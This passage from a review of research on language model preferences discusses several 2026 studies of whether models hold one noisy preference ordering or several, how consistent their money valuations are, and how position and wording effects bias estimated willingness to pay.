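### One noisy ordering or several?

The noise models discussed so far assume that a language model has one set of values, which irrelevant features of the prompt disturb. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a single model contains several preference orderings, each internally consistent, and that different answers come from different orderings.

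They gave seven open models four tasks, each with 50 items. In two tasks, the models judged which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. In the other two, which had correct answers, the models chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

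They first tested whether one ordering plus noise could account for the answers:

1. Score each item by its average share of wins against all the others.
2. Fit a curve that predicts each pair's choice share from the difference between the two scores. The curve must never fall, but it can otherwise take any shape.
3. Simulate 1,000 data sets from that curve.
4. Compare how badly the real and simulated data violate strong stochastic transitivity, which every strict Fechner model satisfies.

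The real violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. Pooling different wordings or orders could have caused this, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each combination of wording and order, and the difference remained in every combination they reported. On average, the amount by which choice probabilities fell short of what strong transitivity requires was 0.02 to 9 percentage points larger than in the simulations, depending on the model and task.

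They then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, the model draws one ordering with probability equal to its weight, then chooses by a logit rule with a tremble.

If a model samples the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, a single utility function fitted to its choices shows indifference between the options, as it did for Si's three equal groups.

Unequal weights can make the single fit more misleading. If the weights are 40%, 35% and 25%, the model picks A over B 65% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of questions about each pair, a logit fit ranks options by their average share of wins, which is 52.5% for A, 55% for B and 42.5% for C. The analyst would report B as the favourite, although A is first in the most common ordering and usually beats B directly.

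The table shows how many orderings the mixture found, adjusted for their weights. Two equally weighted orderings count as 2.0, while a 90:10 split counts as 1.4. An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
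| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The highest counts are the least reliable, because the method allows at most five orderings and was less accurate on simulated data that really had five. DeepSeek-R1 14B's count is almost twice the 2.6 found for human answers to the moral dilemmas, which were pooled from many people. It would be surprising if one model really held that many more moral outlooks than a group of people.

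Finding several orderings also doesn't establish that a model has several sets of values, since the method found them on questions with one right answer. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues sensibly call this structured confusion. On the moral dilemmas, they interpret the orderings as different ethical outlooks, but the fit alone doesn't show whether an ordering reflects an outlook or confusion. Their interpretation is plausible for human answers, where the most common ordering, with a weight of 59%, protects children and pregnant women, and another, with a weight of 26%, protects doctors and executives.

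### Can a noise model explain the violations?

Chawla and colleagues write that no single ordering can account for the answers with any independent and identically distributed noise. Their test covers the strict Fechner models. They also apply the conclusion to Thurstone's model and name the fit by Mazeika and colleagues as an example. But that fit gives each outcome its own variance, so it need not satisfy strong transitivity.

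Unequal variances are a natural explanation for the results on the factual tasks. If a model's estimates of the populations of New York and Boise are precise but its estimate of Denver's is vague, it will compare the first two reliably and choose less consistently in any pair that includes Denver. For DeepSeek-R1, trios that included Denver did violate strong transitivity more than twice as often as average.

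Majority cycles would be harder to explain this way, because Thurstone's model rules them out even with separate variances. Chawla and colleagues describe one in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

With 50 items there are 19,600 possible trios, and the paper doesn't report how many contain a majority cycle. Its main statistic counts cycles together with trios where the majorities are consistent but one of them is too small. Its second statistic is based on products of probabilities and doesn't count cycles. Other studies suggest that true cycles are uncommon. Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of trios for their largest models, and most of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested had very few. These studies used different questions, so their results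 don't establish how common cycles were in this paper's data.

The test also approximates the utility gap between two items by the difference in their average win shares, but two pairs with the same utility gap can have very different gaps in win share. Suppose 48 of the 50 items have utilities near 0 and the other two have utilities of 5 and 6. Under a logit rule with λ = 1, the item at 6 beats the item at 5 in 73% of choices, but both win almost every other comparison, so their average shares are nearly equal. A curve based on those shares would predict the wrong probability even though the logit model is correct. This error is a reason to discount the smallest excesses, but it seems unlikely to explain those of several percentage points.

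A mixture of orderings doesn't explain all the violations either. For OLMo 3 on half-lives, the average excess was about 8 percentage points, one of the largest in the study, but the fitted mixture had only one ordering. The mixture also had only one ordering for Gemma 4 on the moral dilemmas, where the excess was about 3 points.

The best evidence for several orderings comes from prediction tests. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their choice shares from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single logit fit in most cases, with the clearest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. Adding a tremble to the single fit did not make it match the mixture. But they didn't test a single ordering with a separate variance for each item. For 50 items, that model has 98 free parameters, compared with 49 for a single logit fit and 254 for a mixture of five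 with trembles. If it predicted as well as the mixture, there would be little reason to believe in the extra orderings.

### Disagreement that repetition does not remove

The dispute about orderings concerns choice shares, whose interpretation depends on a link function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) avoided link functions by asking for amounts of money. They described a user's preferences to a model and asked it about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. They asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. They also presented two items at listed prices and asked how much the price of the second would have to change for the user to be indifferent between the two.

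Suppose a model's answers value room X at $300 and room Y at $420, and both have the same listed price. If one utility function lies behind the answers, then when asked how much more Y could cost, the model should say $120. Suppose its replies instead average $70. The replies vary from call to call, and asking more often makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the $50 discrepancy. Ford and colleagues therefore split each answer into what the best-fitting utility function implies, a persistent discrepancy, and call-to-call noise.

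Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each answered nine sets of questions, one for each combination of product type and user description, with 15 calls per question. The analysis gave every item its own utility, without assuming which features matter or a particular shape for the noise. On all nine sets, five models were inconsistent with any single utility function. The same was true of Qwen 3.6 27B on four sets.

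The typical discrepancy was 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Valuing the items separately and comparing them directly gave significantly different answers in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, the two methods favoured opposite options by more than sampling error could explain.

Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant failures but the largest discrepancy on hotels, presumably because its answers varied so much that inconsistency was hard to detect. Counting significant failures would therefore be a bad way to rank models by consistency.

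People's valuations also depended on the kind of question in the 2010 experiment by Loomes and colleagues. In both cases, an analyst has to decide which kind of question to rely on. Ford and colleagues asked what a described user would pay, so their audit measured how consistently models judge someone else's preferences, not the models' own.

### An error term without randomness

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, also studied hotel rooms, but inferred money values from choices. They asked each model to choose a room on a user's behalf from each of 240 pairs, which differed in price, view, floor and four other features. They then fitted a logit model and calculated willingness to pay, an exchange rate between a feature and money.

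Reusens and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, so the language models always gave their most likely answer and sampling added almost no noise. A logit model still needs an error term, which they interpret as unobserved variation across the 240 dilemmas, meaning everything the formula leaves out. For example, a language model might value a minibar more in a cheap room, or respond to the order of the options. The researchers describe these errors as normally distributed, which would call for probit, but that mistake matters less than what the errors represent.

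If a model's choices followed the fitted formula perfectly, the best-fitting λ would be infinite. For example, when the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheapest room every time, so Reusens and colleagues could not estimate a logit model. λ here measures how well the formula fits, so it is not directly connected to the λ that Buchanan and Foster read from logits.

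Willingness to pay is a ratio, so λ cancels, but the omitted influences can still bias it. Llama 3.3 70B's estimated willingness to pay for access to the hotel's club was HK$1,874, compared with HK$437 in an earlier study of human guests. The prompt described the club's breakfast and evening cocktails at some length. When Reusens and colleagues mentioned only that the user had access to the club, the estimate fell to HK$864. Some of that fall may be reasonable, because the shorter text gives less information about what the club offers.

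The order of the options also had a large influence. The fitted coefficients imply that being listed first was worth about HK$960 to Llama 3.3 70B, compared with HK$511 for a harbour view, but only about HK$100 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reusens and colleagues acknowledge that a position bias violates their assumption about the errors. They repeated the fits with the options swapped and found similar coefficients.

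They also dropped four smaller models, partly because these kept choosing the first option or seemed to prefer higher prices. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which had the smallest position effect in logits of the open models in Buchanan and Foster's study. But its λ was so small that a position effect of 0.17 logits was equivalent to a difference of over four percentage points in return. At temperature 0, even a tiny logit gap decides the answer, so a weak position effect can dominate if the logit gaps due to content are smaller.

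### Separating the sources of variation

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate several influences on how 189 language models spread probability over the options in 31,554 multiple-choice questions. The questions test knowledge and reasoning, so they have right answers, but the form of a question may affect models' answers about values in much the same way. The analysis gives each language model its own precision, its own bias for each answer position, and its own fallback pattern, which takes over as questions get harder, like a tremble whose rate rises with difficulty.

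The full version predicted a model's answer correctly in 70.7% of held-out cases. Removing any one of the three parts lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, but removing all three lowered it to 65.7%. When one part is removed, the remaining two can evidently make up for most of the loss. A researcher who judged each part by how much accuracy fell without it could therefore wrongly conclude that position hardly matters.

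The studies of preferences use the word "noise" for different things, as the table shows.

| Study | What varies between answers | What the analysis treats as noise | What it treats separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster, open models | Portfolios and their order | Whatever the utility formula misses | Position, which it removes by swapping |
| Chawla and colleagues | Sampling, wording and order | Sampling and trembles within one ordering | Switching between orderings |
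| Ford and colleagues | Sampling and the kind of question | Differences between identical calls | Disagreement between kinds of question |
| Reusens and colleagues | The features of the rooms | Whatever the utility formula misses | An average preference for one slot |

Repeating a prompt reduces only sampling error, and reading the logits removes it. A researcher has to swap the options to measure a position effect and reword the question to measure a wording effect. Averaging over many wordings gives a more stable number, but another set of wordings could give a different one.

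Switching between orderings is the hardest to isolate. Chawla and colleagues asked every question separately, so their data can't show whether two answers came from the same ordering. A researcher could instead put several related dilemmas in one conversation. If the model switches between orderings, it should be more likely to protect children in the later dilemmas when it has protected them in the first. But the model would see its earlier answers and might repeat them to stay consistent. To avoid this, the researcher could have the model reason about the first dilemma, then copy the conversation and ask a different follow-up question in each copy. Answers from copies of the same conversation should then agree more often than answers from separate conversations.
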